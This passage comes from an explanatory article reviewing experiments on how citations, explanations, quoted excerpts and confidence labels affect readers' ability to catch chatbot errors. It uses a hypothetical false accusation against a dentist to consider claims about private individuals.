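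Voters also favoured answers that cited social media and community sites such as Substack, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles are often too broad or out of date for what people asked. This preference is reasonable for sports news, but when someone asks whether a dentist has a disciplinary record, it would reward a model for citing gossip.

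### Which displays help readers catch errors?

Trust is useful only if it goes up for right answers and down for wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, relevant pages.

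| What Theta showed | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Sources without an explanation helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Still, about two-thirds accepted the wrong answer, and they were more confident than people who had seen no sources. Adding a fluent explanation removed most of the benefit. This is discouraging for questions about people, because chatbots normally explain their answers and would rarely answer "Was Ana Reyl suspended?" with only "Yes" and three links.

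Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have clicked more, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. Those who clicked may have had a low success rate partly because the researchers found the pages for each wrong answer by asking a search tool why that answer was correct.

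Showing the evidence next to the claim means readers don't have to click through to it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts saw an AI system's verdict on various claims and could easily inspect the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every condition, though less often when the system also supplied a written explanation. In interviews with eight young chatbot users, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for short excerpts from the source over plain links.

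Quoted passages are probably the most promising of these designs for claims about people, though neither study measured how many more errors readers catch with them than with links. A reader who sees "the board dismissed the complaint" beside "the board suspended her" can tell that the two conflict without opening the source. To guard against namesake errors, the excerpt should also include the town or licence number if the page has one.

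Confidence labels had much less effect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Beneath the answer, people saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a cautious or confident sentence, or nothing. On a five-point scale, they rated answers with high-confidence signals 0.15 points more accurate than those with low-confidence signals. They rated right answers 0.15 points above wrong ones, and no form of confidence signal significantly widened that gap.

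The experiment's design partly explains this. The researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information about which answers were right. If the two effects add up, a label that was always correct would have widened the gap to about 0.3 points, which is still small. Participants also couldn't click on anything in a screenshot.

Another problem with percentages is that people in the interviews interpreted them differently. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. A patient who thinks the chatbot has already checked will see no need to look up Reyl's record.

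Highlighting doubtful passages has mixed effects. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring the text by the model's confidence reduced trust even when some of it was green for high confidence, and people spent less time on the answers. Li and Aral didn't test whether trust fell more for false claims than for true ones. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for accusations, since a patient who doubts a true report of a suspension can still look it up on the board's website.

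These experiments tested only warnings about the model's confidence. A warning such as "the linked page does not mention a suspension" would be more useful for tracing, because readers would know what is wrong and could confirm it in seconds.

### Who checks, and why

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified some answers, though not all. Searching online was one of the most common methods. People rarely click on the links in overviews, but both findings can be true, because the survey figure includes people who check only now and then, and people tend to overstate good habits. Professionals sometimes fail to check sources too. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers said they copied references into their papers without checking them.

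*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that the more people already trusted chatbots, the less they checked the answers, and that this trust was the strongest predictor of whether they checked. Knowing more about chatbots made no difference to whether people checked, but it made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people how chatbots fail may therefore help them judge what they find without making them check more often.

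None of these studies reports results for claims about private individuals. The subjects were mostly trivia, policy, health and gardening. Some of Pew's panellists and Ding's participants may have asked about people, but neither study separates those questions. Readers could be more likely to check an accusation, since 38.9% of survey respondents said that high stakes made them double-check. However, a false accusation would mostly harm Reyl, not the reader. A patient who wrongly avoids her loses little by choosing another dentist, so they have little reason to spend five minutes on the board's website.

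The method in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) would suit a study of how readers check sources. Its participants judge whether answers that an AI system extracted from news articles are correct, when about 30% are wrong. They are given the whole document, the three most relevant passages or a model's explanation. Researchers could do the same with biographies of invented dentists and include some realistic orders against someone with the same name. Readers who open such an order and see the dentist's name might well become more certain of a false claim than those who never open it.

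The studies also don't test people checking claims about themselves. Reyl would already know that she had never been suspended, but she would need the source to find out whether a page makes the false claim and whom to ask for a correction. An excerpt and a working link might help her considerably even if no patient opened the link, but experiments that measure only readers' trust and accuracy would miss that benefit.
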